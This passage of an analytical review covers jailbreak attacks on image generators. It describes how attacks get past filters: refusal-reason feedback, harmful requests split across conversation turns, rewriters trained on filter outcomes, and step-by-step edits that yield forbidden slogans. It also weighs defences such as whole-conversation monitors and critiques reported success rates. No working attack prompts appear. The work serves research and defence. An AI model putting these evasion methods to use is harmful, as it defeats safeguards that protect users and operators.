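OptJail stores the last ten failures for the current goal. If a text filter rejects a prompt, the attacker model receives the reason, when there is one. If the prompt passes, the program generates a picture and gives the attacker model the picture's CLIP similarity to the original request. The attacker model uses this feedback and the stored failures to rewrite the prompt.

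OptJail's bypass rate was 99.0% against ShieldLM (with an average of 8.5 queries), 97.0% against GPT-4.1 and 83.5% against DeepSeek-V3. The older attacks had far lower rates in the same tests, and the reasons for refusal may explain part of the difference. A language model used as a filter can explain its decision, but a commercial service doesn't have to pass the explanation on.

A high similarity score also doesn't show that the image still contains the forbidden content. In the paper's running example, successive rewrites removed the explicit wording and left a much milder description of the same scene. CLIP could still give the picture a high score because the people, setting and mood had not changed. A judge would have to check for the forbidden element separately.

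OptJail deals with image filters in a second stage, which adds one of several harmless visual details to the prompt and records how well each works. After trying a detail, it updates the detail's value Q using the reward r:

new Q = (1 − α)Q + αr

The reward is 1 if the picture passes the filter, plus up to about 0.4 or slightly more for staying close to the prompt. If a detail has a value of 0.5, α is 0.2 and the reward is 1.4, the new value is 0.68. The program usually favours details with higher values but still tries the others. Here the attacker's only record is one number for each detail.

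The four attacks differ in both the feedback they use and how much of it they keep.

| Attack | Feedback during the search | Memory | Judge | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIRT | Image classifiers' scores | Four example prompts | Two image classifiers | 1,000 per run |
| ART | The latest picture | The latest prompt | Text and image detectors, after the run | 51 per run, plus later tests |
| JailFuzzer | Blocks and similarity to the goal | Past successes and failures across goals | Vision-language model and CLIP | About 3 to 15 per goal |
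| OptJail | Reasons for refusal, similarity and image-filter results | Last ten failures, plus a value for each visual detail | Filters and CLIP | 8.5 per goal against ShieldLM |

### What one picture can teach an attacker

The more often a filter blocks, the less an attacker learns from each bare block. In information theory, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. If a filter blocks nine attempts in ten, a block carries only 0.15 bits and a pass carries 3.3. An attacker who receives mostly bare blocks therefore learns slowly.

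A picture contains much more information, but a model has to interpret it. JailFuzzer found that its vision-language model gave inconsistent answers about whether a picture matched the request, so it used CLIP with a fixed threshold instead. CLIP is more consistent, but it gives only one number, which doesn't show what is missing from the picture.

Another difficulty is that the score varies with the seed. Suppose an attacker tests the prompt "an otter by a river in an orange scarf" with five seeds and gets CLIP scores of 0.29, 0.21, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.23. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.034. If success requires a score of at least 0.26, the first picture counts as a success and the second as a failure, although the prompt is the same.

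Two of the five pictures pass. If that 40% is the prompt's true success rate, an attack that stops at the first success has a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance of succeeding within five tries. Re-using that prompt once would still succeed only 40% of the time. Similar luck would help explain why JailFuzzer's prompts passed image filters only about half the time on re-use.

Random variation also makes it harder to tell whether a revision has helped. Suppose the revised prompt has a true average score of 0.27 and the old one 0.25, with the same spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the attacker compares one picture from each, the worse prompt scores higher about 34% of the time. With five pictures from each, the worse prompt has the higher average about 18% of the time, but the comparison takes ten queries instead of two. On an open model, the attacker can avoid this noise by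 fixing the seed, but may then find a prompt that works only with that seed.

ART's vision-language model could process only one picture at a time, which the researchers list as a limitation. They generated the extra pictures after the search, so the search couldn't use them. Each round took about 20 seconds, including image generation, and averaging over five seeds in every round would have made the search much slower.

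### More rounds do not prove more learning

In *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, Xu, Chen and colleagues combined the kinds of feedback that FLIRT and ART use separately. Their attack, FGPI, gives one vision-language model both the image and the detectors' verdicts. The model explains the result, plans a change and rewrites the prompt.

Starting from 560 prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1, FGPI produced an unsafe picture within three rounds for 77.9% of them, compared with 70.0% for FLIRT and 56.4% for ART. When Xu and colleagues counted only prompts that their text detectors classified as safe, the rates were 76.6% for FGPI, 31.8% for FLIRT and 50.9% for ART. The starting prompts produced unsafe pictures 30.4% of the time without any attack, so part of each method's success came from the starting prompts themselves.

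In another test, FGPI wrote its own starting prompts, and its success rate rose with each round, from 38.2% before any revision to 53.9% after one round, 80.2% after three and 88.6% after five. Repeated attempts can produce the same pattern without any learning. If every goal were equally hard and each prompt had an independent 38.2% chance of success, the chance that the first prompt or one of three replacements would succeed would be 1 − 0.618⁴, or about 85%, which is higher than the 80.2% FGPI reached.

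The calculation doesn't show that the feedback was useless, because the goals that remain after the first attempt are probably harder, and repeated attempts would help less with those. But the rise alone doesn't show whether FGPI learned from the feedback or succeeded by chance over more attempts. To find out, the researchers would need to give FGPI the same number of new prompts for each goal without feedback.

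The same uncertainty affects the results on DALL·E 3, where success rose from 56.4% to 85.7% over three rounds in 140 trials. It also affects JailFuzzer's gains, from 33% after the first pass to 62% after the second and 97% after the third, but JailFuzzer also has a separate test without memory, which is stronger evidence.

### Learning before the attack

An attacker can also learn in advance. *JANUS* (2026) separates attacks that refine one prompt from those that train a model to generate prompts. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PromptTune, which is one of the second kind. After training, its attacker model rewrites each new request once, without querying the target further to refine it. Its memory is in the model's weights, which stay fixed during the attack. GenBreak also trains its attacker model beforehand.

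To train PromptTune, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter language model write two versions of each unsafe request, then sent both to the image generator. Each version's score was the CLIP similarity between its picture and the original request, or zero if the version was blocked. If at least one version scored above 0.26, the pair became a training example, with the higher-scoring version as the preferred answer. The researchers discarded the other pairs because the model could not learn from them.

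The rewriting model was then trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer than the rejected one. Depending on the test set, 10% to 15% of the original requests passed a text classifier. This rose to 23% to 29% when the untrained model rewrote the requests, and to 70% to 83% after training.

Failures were an important part of the training. A version that learned only from the preferred answers passed the text classifier 13–32% of the time, no consistent improvement over the untrained model. FLIRT keeps only successful prompts as examples, so it may be missing useful information. Training made less difference against an image filter, where the bypass rate rose from 59–75% to 66–85%.

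*JANUS* argues that attacks of this kind typically need language models with tens of billions of parameters to perform well. PromptTune did well against text filters with a much smaller model, but its training set had 66,000 pairs, which implies at least 132,000 queries. SneakyPrompt averaged 6.55 queries per goal against the text classifier on one test set, so PromptTune would need about 24,000 goals to save as many queries as its training used. The training queries take only computing time on an open model, but they would be expensive and easy to notice on a commercial service.

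Jiang and colleagues also used PromptTune's rewritten requests as starting points for SneakyPrompt. This reduced the average number of queries in 14 of 15 tests and, against the text classifier, raised the bypass rate from 46–88% to 96–98%. Training before the attack can therefore complement feedback during it by providing a better first attempt.

### Finer feedback, and a less favourable retest

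Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented MIND in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*. MIND keeps an estimate of the target's defences and distinguishes between refused prompts, blocked pictures, harmless pictures and unsafe pictures that don't match the goal. They compared it with six older attacks on 95 sexual prompts. The table shows attack success rates, with a range for MIND because they tested it with two attacker models.

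| Target | MMA-Diffusion | JailFuzzer | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, keyword list | 96.8% | 64.2% | 93.7–100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, text classifier | 42.1% | 28.4% | 80.0–88.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, own filter | 49.5% | 12.6% | 86.3–89.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, three combined defences | 4.2% | 7.4% | 19.0–24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.1% | 5.3% | 61.1–70.5% |

JailFuzzer did far worse than in its own paper, where it got past Stable Diffusion's built-in filter every time. The difference is probably due in part to how success was measured, since a picture can resemble the request without being explicit. The prompts and settings also differed, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues had an interest in showing that MIND was better.

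MMA-Diffusion outperformed JailFuzzer on four of the five targets in the table, even though it searches offline on a text encoder and uses no feedback from the target. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that feedback makes an attack stronger. MMA-Diffusion had an advantage on Stable Diffusion 1.5 because it used that model's own encoder, but this doesn't explain its lead on Gemini. A feedback loop is limited by the prompts its attacker model can write and by the judge that scores them.

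MIND's much higher rates suggest that more detailed feedback can help, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because MIND also uses a different search and a memory of successful strategies. Even MIND usually failed against three defences combined, which were Stable Diffusion's own filter, a text classifier and a method that steers the image model away from unsafe content. Its success rates against each defence alone would imply a rate of about 40% against all three if its chances of getting past each were independent, but the actual rate was 19% to 24%. Prompts mild enough to pass the text classifier may have had too little unsafe content left for any to appear in the image after steering.

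## Image systems that remember the conversation: a comparison case

An attacker facing a stateless image generator has to put the whole request into each prompt. If the system keeps the conversation, the attacker can spread the request over several turns, and Zhao and colleagues designed the Inception attack to do this. They also ran Chain of Attack on a system with memory. That test helps separate two reasons a chat attack might fail on an image generator. The generator may not keep the conversation, or it may keep all of it and draw the wrong parts.

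### Three ways of storing a conversation

Image APIs typically treated each request separately, unlike the chat services, so Zhao and colleagues built their own system, VisionFlow, to test attacks over several turns. It adds a memory and a set of filters to an open image model, usually Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The system's input filter checks each new prompt without the earlier turns. The system stores a prompt only if the resulting picture also passes the output filter. Blocked prompts are therefore left out of the conversation history, much as Crescendo's program deletes refused turns from a chat model's history.

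VisionFlow can use any of three kinds of memory:

- **Buffer memory** joins all the turns into one long prompt.
- **Summary memory** uses a language model to condense the turns. Zhao and colleagues write that DALL·E 3 worked this way.
- **Vector memory** stores each turn as a list of numbers and retrieves the turns closest in meaning to the current one.

Suppose a user asks for an otter, then a riverbank, then an orange scarf, and finally evening light. Buffer memory forwards all four requests. Summary memory might produce "an otter in an orange scarf on a riverbank at dusk". Vector memory might retrieve the riverbank because it is relevant to the light, but leave out the scarf.

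Zhao and colleagues tested this by dividing prompts into turns, with the filters off, and comparing the memory's text with the original prompt. On one set of prompts, the similarity was 0.82 for summary memory and 0.65 for vector memory, where 1 means identical text. They suggest that vector memory did worse because it considered only five turns.

### How a request can pass in pieces

The argument for spreading a request over turns is a simple piece of arithmetic. Suppose a request has a harm score H, and the input filter blocks any prompt that scores w or more. If the attacker divides the request evenly over N turns, every turn passes when

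H / N < w

With H = 0.8 and w = 0.3, two turns would score 0.4 each and the filter would block them. Three turns would score about 0.27 each and pass. A stateless target allows only one turn (N = 1), so the request would score the full 0.8 and the filter would block it.

Harm rarely divides so evenly. If an operator bans scarves, the otter and the riverbank score 0 and the scarf accounts for all 0.8. Extra turns about the riverbank don't help, because the score that matters is that of the most harmful turn. Zhao and colleagues concede that the division can't be perfectly even, particularly with few turns, but argue that an attacker can in principle keep dividing. In practice, each new piece requires another query, and some of the meaning may be lost.

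When the filter blocks a piece of the request, Inception breaks that piece down further and tries again, until every piece passes or the query budget runs out. The attack therefore uses both the attacker's record of the pieces that have passed and the target's memory, where those pieces are combined into a request.

This step raised the attack's success rate on UnsafeDiff, a set of 30 prompts, to 28.7%, from 19.0% when the program just dropped the blocked pieces. Dividing the text into equal lengths gave a rate of 18.3%. Equal lengths of text don't contain equal amounts of harm, so this result doesn't directly test the even-split assumption, but it shows that success depends on more than the number of pieces.

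The arithmetic also applies only to a filter that reads one turn at a time. An image filter checks the finished picture, which recombines the pieces split across turns. As expected, image filters did better than text filters. Inception's average success rate was 45.3% against text filters alone, 34.6% against image filters alone and 33.6% against both.

### The main comparison

For the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues used buffer memory and OpenAI's moderation tools for text and pictures. They tested six attacks on UnsafeDiff and on VBCDE, the 100 prompts that Deng and Chen collected for Divide-and-Conquer. GPT-4o judged whether each picture was unsafe.

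| Attack | Success on VBCDE | Average queries | Success on re-use | Success on UnsafeDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 32.3% | 12.2 | 26.3% | 28.7% |
| SneakyPrompt | 12.3% | 34.4 | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 9.7% | None | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 9.3% | None | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 4.7% | 17.7 | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 3.3% | None | 2.7% | 2.0% |

The query counts and re-use rates are for VBCDE. Three of the attacks prepare their prompts without querying the target. The rates on VBCDE are consistent with 300 trials, or three per prompt, so Inception's lead of 20 percentage points over SneakyPrompt is much too large to be due to chance. A test on 1,000 prompts from another collection gave similar results, with 26.8% for Inception, 9.2% for Divide-and-Conquer and 2.4% for Chain of Attack.

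These rates are far below the rates SneakyPrompt and Divide-and-Conquer reported for themselves, mainly because those were bypass rates. Here a picture had to pass two filters and still look unsafe to the judge, but the judge didn't have to decide whether it matched the request. Zhao and colleagues measured that separately with CLIP, and Inception also scored highest on that measure for both sets.

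To check the judge, three of the researchers labelled a set of pictures. GPT-4o identified 93.7% of the unsafe pictures and never labelled a safe one unsafe. The test was fairly easy because the safe pictures came from prompts about subjects such as food and landscapes, and the researchers kept only the pictures on which all three agreed. This excluded borderline pictures, which a judge is most likely to get wrong.

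The re-use rates, which apparently count all prompts, not just those that worked at first, fell by about a fifth for Inception. VisionFlow keeps the same seed throughout a conversation, so a search can find prompts that work only with that seed. The effect of the query budget fits this explanation, since a larger budget kept raising the success rate of the first attack, but the re-use rate peaked at 20 queries and then declined.

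It is less clear which kind of memory makes a system most vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems with better memory are easier to attack because they capture the user's intent more accurately. They report first-attack success on UnsafeDiff of 40% with buffer memory and 30% with summary memory, but their main comparison gives 28.7% for buffer memory on the same prompts. On re-use, summary memory was slightly more vulnerable than buffer memory on both sets, and vector memory was the least vulnerable. The evidence supports the conclusion for vector memory, which tends to lose details, but doesn't show which of the other two is more vulnerable.

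### Chain of Attack had a memory to work with and still failed

VisionFlow tested Chain of Attack on a target that remembered every accepted turn, and the attack succeeded on only 4.7% of attempts on VBCDE. Chain of Attack should lose its main advantage against a stateless target, but statelessness can't explain this result. Semantic drift probably explains much of it.

Chain of Attack uses its early turns to set up a situation, such as a school lesson, that makes the last request seem reasonable. VisionFlow's memory passes this situation to the image model with the rest of the conversation, and the model tries to draw it.

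Suppose an attack has five turns of 20 words each, and only the last mentions the scarf. The scarf then gets at most a fifth of the combined prompt, and the picture may show a crowded winter market where nobody would notice it. By contrast, each turn in Inception describes part of the intended picture, so combining them brings the picture closer to the goal.

CLIP scores support this explanation, most clearly in tests on three commercial services, where Chain of Attack's pictures had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 to pictures of the original request, compared with 0.57 to 0.71 for SneakyPrompt and 0.78 to 0.82 for Inception. The evidence from VisionFlow is more mixed. On UnsafeDiff, Chain of Attack's pictures were almost as close to the target as those of Divide-and-Conquer (0.617 against 0.634), which succeeded three times as often. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the filters blocked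 Chain of Attack, so refusals may have contributed too. They also made their own adaptation of the attack for images, and someone trying to make it succeed might have adapted it better.

Inception can also drift. Zhao and colleagues found that when a request was divided and summarized many times, the result could become so mild that it passed every filter but no longer showed the intended scene.

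### How much of Inception's success depends on memory

If a request gets past the filter because its harm is spread over several turns, a filter that reads all the turns together should stop it. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a "memory scanner", which applies OpenAI's moderation tool to the combined text before the image model receives it. In the example above, the scanner would find the full 0.8 and block the request.

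It reduced Inception's success rate only modestly, from 32.3% to 27.7% on VBCDE and from 28.7% to 21.3% on UnsafeDiff. If there were 300 trials, the first drop could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that once a concept is divided into harmless descriptions, joining them in memory doesn't restore the original concept. A text filter may not recognise a strip of wool, an orange colour and something around an otter's neck as a "scarf", even though the picture shows one. In that case, the harm scores of the pieces add up to less than H, contrary to the simple model.

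With buffer memory, the scanner reads roughly the same text that the image model will receive. If that text passes, an attacker could presumably send it as one prompt to a stateless version of the same system, and it would pass there too. Memory may therefore not be the main vulnerability, and most of Inception's success may come from rewording the request, as Divide-and-Conquer does, rather than from spreading it over turns.

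VisionFlow's single-turn mode could test this directly, but the paper's ablations don't include a run with Inception's finished pieces joined into one prompt. The closest is a version that rewrites the whole request without dividing it. It succeeded 16.7% of the time on UnsafeDiff, 12 percentage points less than the full attack, while the scanner made a difference of about 7 points. Neither figure isolates the effect of memory, because the undivided version also had different wording and Inception could adapt to the scanner by sending more queries. Still, both suggest that spreading the request accounts for less than half of the attack's success.

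### Other defences, and a scanner that did better

Zhao and colleagues also tried a defense in which a model captions each picture and a text filter checks the caption. Adding this to the existing image filter reduced Inception's success rate on VBCDE to 26.7%, slightly lower than the memory scanner did. The success rate rose to 41.7% when the caption check replaced the image filter, presumably because captions leave out some of what makes a picture unsafe.

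Perplexity checks did much worse. They rely on a language model assigning a low probability to requests assembled from fragments, but honest users also build their requests a piece at a time. At one threshold from earlier work, the checks flagged harmless conversations at least as often as attacks. At a higher threshold, they flagged few harmless conversations but missed more than 80% of the attacks.

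The comparison may be somewhat unfair to perplexity checks, because Zhao and colleagues made the harmless conversations by dividing ordinary prompts the same way Inception divides unsafe ones. Real users' follow-up requests may look quite different. Without a collection of real conversations, it is hard to know how many false alarms the check would cause.

A monitor that reads the whole conversation can work much better on a different problem. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied sets of two to five pictures that are harmless individually but tell a hateful story together. They ran 330 story configurations three times on each of five conversational image models from Google and OpenAI, keeping the conversation history and retrying a refused prompt only once. Between 2.2% and 6.2% of attempts failed to produce a full set of pictures. Human judges found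 that about 79% to 94% of all attempts, including those failures, produced a hateful story, depending on the model.

Their monitor used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, to read all the prompts so far before the system generated each picture. It caught 107 of 110 hateful stories (97.3%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 110 harmless ones (1.82%). When the researchers gave the same model the finished pictures and asked for a direct judgment, it caught at most 67.5%.

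This monitor did much better than Zhao and colleagues' scanner for several reasons. It used a general language model told to consider the whole story, while the scanner used a standard moderation tool. The stories' prompts also stated all their content openly and were hateful only in combination. Most importantly, nobody tried to evade the monitor. Inception could change its prompts after each refusal, but Leng and colleagues wrote theirs in advance. Their result is good evidence that the history contains useful information, but much weaker evidence that a monitor would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

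### Results on commercial services

Zhao and colleagues tried three of the attacks on commercial services that remember the conversation. They prepared the prompts on VisionFlow before sending them to the services, so the feedback came from VisionFlow rather than the services. The table gives the success rates.

| Service | Inception | SneakyPrompt | Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, through ChatGPT | 48.0% | 18.7% | 9.3% |
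| Imagen, through Gemini | 52.3% | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| Aurora, through Grok | 56.7% | 27.3% | 17.7% |

All three attacks did better here than on VisionFlow, which is surprising because the prompts were written against VisionFlow. The services may have had weaker filters, or better image models that followed the prompts more closely. The researchers may also have sent only prompts that had already worked on VisionFlow, but they don't make clear how they chose them. In that case, a 48% success rate on the 32.3% of VBCDE attempts that had worked on VisionFlow would be about 16% of all VBCDE attempts.

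The attacks ranked in the same order on every service, so the comparison between attacks is more reliable than the absolute rates. Inception may lead because the services use memory, but its wording may also explain the lead, for the same reason as on VisionFlow.

### When the picture carries the conversation

A system can also build on earlier turns without storing any text, if the user asks it to edit the last picture. In the notation used for stateless targets, each new picture is then

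y(t) = M(y(t−1), x(t), seed)

The previous picture, y(t−1), reflects everything that has happened so far. If the user uploads it again, it becomes part of the request, so the system can still be stateless.

In *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) used the system's memory of the conversation to split a forbidden request into a harmless first picture and one or more edits. They started with 150 requests that four services had all refused, and a language model turned these into 1,070 sequences, usually of two steps. The researchers entered the sequences by hand on the services' websites. Three annotators then decided by majority whether the service had complied and whether the result was harmful.

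The attack succeeded with 54.8% of the sequences on GPT-4V, 62.3% on GPT-4o, 32.5% on Gemini 1.5 and 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are now old models. *Beyond Visual Safety* (2026) reports that a baseline labelled "Chain", probably this attack, succeeded 3.6% of the time on GPT-5 but 55.0% on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Most of the requests were for pictures of offensive slogans, and only 19.3% of the sequences involved no text in the picture. Edits to words succeeded 51% of the time on average, and edits to other parts of the picture 39%. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the non-text edits succeeded just 11% of the time. The overall rates therefore reflect success at getting a service to write forbidden words more than success at getting it to draw a forbidden scene. Semantic drift is also less of a problem with a slogan, because a correct final edit produces exactly the intended text.

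Wang and colleagues also compared Chain-of-Jailbreak with five simple chat jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play a role. On 50 of the requests, Chain-of-Jailbreak succeeded 60% to 86% of the time, while none of the others exceeded 14%. But these rates count requests instead of sequences, and each request had about seven sequences. If a request counted as a success when any of its sequences worked, Chain-of-Jailbreak had several chances at each request, while the others apparently had one. Its success rate per sequence was still higher than theirs on every service, though by a smaller margin.

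The proposed defence adds an instruction to each request telling the model to think before drawing. Wang and colleagues tested it on 40 sequences that had succeeded on all four services. Asking the model to describe the picture first stopped 3% of them on GPT-4V and none on GPT-4o, but about half on the Gemini models. Asking it to decide whether the picture would be safe stopped 90% to 98%, and asking for both stopped 93% to 100%.

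These figures are impressive for one added instruction, and they suggest that the models could detect the harm when told to check for it. But the test included no harmless requests, so it didn't measure how often the defence would wrongly block them. Some of the 40 sequences might also have failed on a second attempt without any defence. The researchers put the instruction in the user's message because they couldn't change the services' settings. An operator would need to put it where an attacker couldn't remove or contradict it.

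### The same goals with and without earlier turns

None of these attacks was tested with the same goal and wording both with and without memory. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) come closer. They wrote 781 descriptions of unsafe pictures and turned them into several kinds of request, including a single text prompt, a single edit of a supplied picture, and a four-turn series in which each turn after the first edits the previous picture. Three models judged the results, and their average scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample.

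| Model | One text prompt | One edit | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | 60.2% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 17.4% |

The two commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, produced unsafe pictures more often over four turns than from a single prompt. The other three models, all open, produced them less often over four turns, as did the five remaining open models that Lee and colleagues tested both ways. This is probably because the open models don't refuse requests, so splitting a request across turns doesn't help the attacker, and each edit may lose some of the intended content. On the commercial models, splitting the request apparently helped get past the safeguards enough to outweigh that loss.

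The gain was small, at 4.9 percentage points on GPT-5 and 9.9 on Gemini 2.5. Lee and colleagues used fixed prompts, so an attacker who adapted to refusals might gain more. A single edit, which needs no memory, provided about half of the gain on GPT-5 and three quarters of it on Gemini.

Testers could now separate the effect of the stored text from that of the picture more directly. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its conversational API has a setting that forces the model either to draw a new picture or to edit one already in the conversation. Running the same goals under both settings, with and without the earlier turns, would show how much an attacker gains from each.

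## What OpenAI's image safety tests measure, and what an adaptive test would add

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major image release, describing the safeguards and how they performed in testing. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (21 April 2026) and the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 (8 September) both report that about 1% of prompts designed to break the rules led to an unsafe picture that the safeguards did not stop. Neither card reports an adaptive test, in which the tester chooses each attempt based on earlier results. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a newer card, for ChatGPT Images 2.6, so the September figures describe the previous release.

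### Three outcomes for each prompt

The September test covered every layer of the system, from the first policy check on the request to the last check on the finished picture. When a user uploads a picture to edit, the system also checks the picture and the prompt together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can produce a malicious edit.

OpenAI tested two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, and used ChatGPT Images 2.0 as a baseline. Each prompt led to a safe picture, an unsafe picture or a block.

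| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| Blocked | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the prompts to produce forbidden pictures. The last row is close to the success rate of an attack limited to one query, although the card doesn't describe any check that the picture matched the request.

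The percentages are consistent with 34, 44 and 51 unsafe pictures out of 3,112 prompts, the number of prompts in the April test. Sunburst's 34 is a third lower than the baseline's 51, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in unsafe pictures between either new model and the baseline. It used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same prompts and counts only those where their outcomes differed.

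That result also implies that most of the prompts that worked on one model failed on the other, even though the two have similar safeguards. If all 34 prompts that worked on Sunburst had also worked on 2.0, the outcomes would have differed on 17 prompts, all in Sunburst's favour, and the difference would have been highly significant. With these counts, the difference can be non-significant only if eight or fewer prompts worked on both models.

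The rates also depend on how OpenAI ran the test. ChatGPT Images 2.0 let through 27 unsafe pictures out of 3,112 (0.87%) in April and 1.64% in September. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large change, so OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grading or the safeguards. Comparing models within one card is more reliable than comparing figures from different cards.

### The average hides large differences between categories

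The safe and blocked columns below are for Sunburst.

| Category | Safe | Blocked | Unsafe, Sunburst | Unsafe, Flare | Unsafe, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
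| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Some of these rates are based on very few pictures. The extremism figures are consistent with a sample of 39 prompts, which would make the baseline's 2.56% a single unsafe picture. Zero unsafe pictures out of 39 is compatible with a true rate as high as 7%.

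Wrongdoing looks like the weakest category, especially when prompts that ended in safe pictures are excluded. Of the remaining wrongdoing prompts, about 22% produced an unsafe picture that reached the user, compared with 0.6% for sexual prompts. An attacker who learned to stop the model from turning wrongdoing requests into safe pictures might therefore find the remaining safeguards fairly easy to pass.

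An attacker refining its prompts would also get different feedback depending on the category. Sunburst returned a picture for about 91% of political prompts but only 11% of sexual ones. In the sexual category, the attacker would have to learn mostly from blocked prompts, which provide little information.

OpenAI includes jailbreak attempts in the "Other" row, along with religious figures, compromising depictions of real people and several other subjects. The 1.64% rate for that row is therefore not a jailbreak success rate, even for fixed prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to "a fixed adversarial test set" and the safeguards as they were configured.

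### What each layer caught in April

The April card gives fewer details about categories but more about the filters. OpenAI generated a picture from each prompt, and an automated grader used the consensus of ten judgments to decide whether the picture broke the rules. OpenAI then measured how many of the unsafe pictures the prompt check and the image check would each have stopped. It tested a standard mode and a thinking mode, which uses reasoning and tools before drawing.

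| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged unsafe before blocking | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Unsafe pictures caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe pictures caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Unsafe pictures caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

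The two modes have almost the same final rate, even though thinking mode produced far fewer unsafe pictures in the first place. OpenAI attributes this reduction to training the model to turn an unsafe request into a safe one. But the checks missed 12.5% of the unsafe pictures that thinking mode did produce, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. Perhaps the unsafe pictures that remained were subtler and harder to detect.

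In standard mode, an adaptive attacker mainly has to get past the checks. In thinking mode, it mainly has to stop the model from changing the request, and a returned picture shows how far the model changed it. Testing with a fixed set of prompts can't show which of these two tasks is easier for an attacker to learn.

A prompt that got past one check was not much more likely to get past the other. If the two checks' mistakes were independent, both would miss 2.9% of unsafe pictures in standard mode (12.7% × 22.8%) and 12.0% in thinking mode. The actual rates were only slightly higher.

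That may not hold for a refining attacker, who would search for prompts that get past both. The attacker might still fail, because wording mild enough to pass the prompt check may no longer produce the unsafe picture. MIND, the attack that profiles a target's defences, did worse against three defences combined than its results against each one alone would suggest.

### What a 1% success rate can mean

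Suppose 1% of goals succeed on a single attempt, and the attacker may make 100. If every goal has an independent 1% chance on each attempt, the attacker will succeed on

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of them. But if the same 1% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, the rate after 100 attempts is still 1%. A single-attempt average of 1% fits both cases.

More generally, let goal i have a chance pᵢ of succeeding on each attempt. If attempts are independent, the expected share of G goals that succeed within k attempts is

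S(k) = 1 − (1/G) Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

The result depends on how the chances are spread over the goals, as these invented cases show.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% for a tenth of goals, 0% for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 100% for one goal in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For Sunburst, the same reasoning gives a range of 1.09% to about 67% after 100 attempts. The McNemar result suggests that success isn't confined to a few prompts that work on every model, but a prompt could still work every time on one model and never on another.

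OpenAI could narrow the range with data it already has, by counting how many different prompts got an unsafe picture past both checks. Thinking mode produced so few unsafe pictures that the company ran each prompt an average of about 2.2 times and pooled the results, to have enough to measure how well the checks worked. The 58 pictures that both checks missed could have come from as many as 58 prompts (1.9% of the set) or as few as about 26 that succeeded every time (0.8%).

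Repeating the Crescendo attack against Claude Opus 4.6, a chat model, raised the attack's success rate a good deal, but by much less than it would have if every goal had been equally hard.

None of these calculations includes learning, so an adaptive attack could exceed even 67%. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and feedback raises it by one percentage point after each failure. Within ten attempts, the attacker would succeed on 43% of goals, compared with at most 9.6% without learning.

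### Separating repetition from learning

An adaptive test has to distinguish an attacker that learns from one that keeps trying. It could use 300 goals and allow up to 100 requests per goal for each of three attacks:

- **Resend** sends the same prompt every time.
- **Rewrite** has an attacker model write a new prompt each time, without any results from the target.
- **Refine** has the same attacker model use the record of earlier prompts and results.

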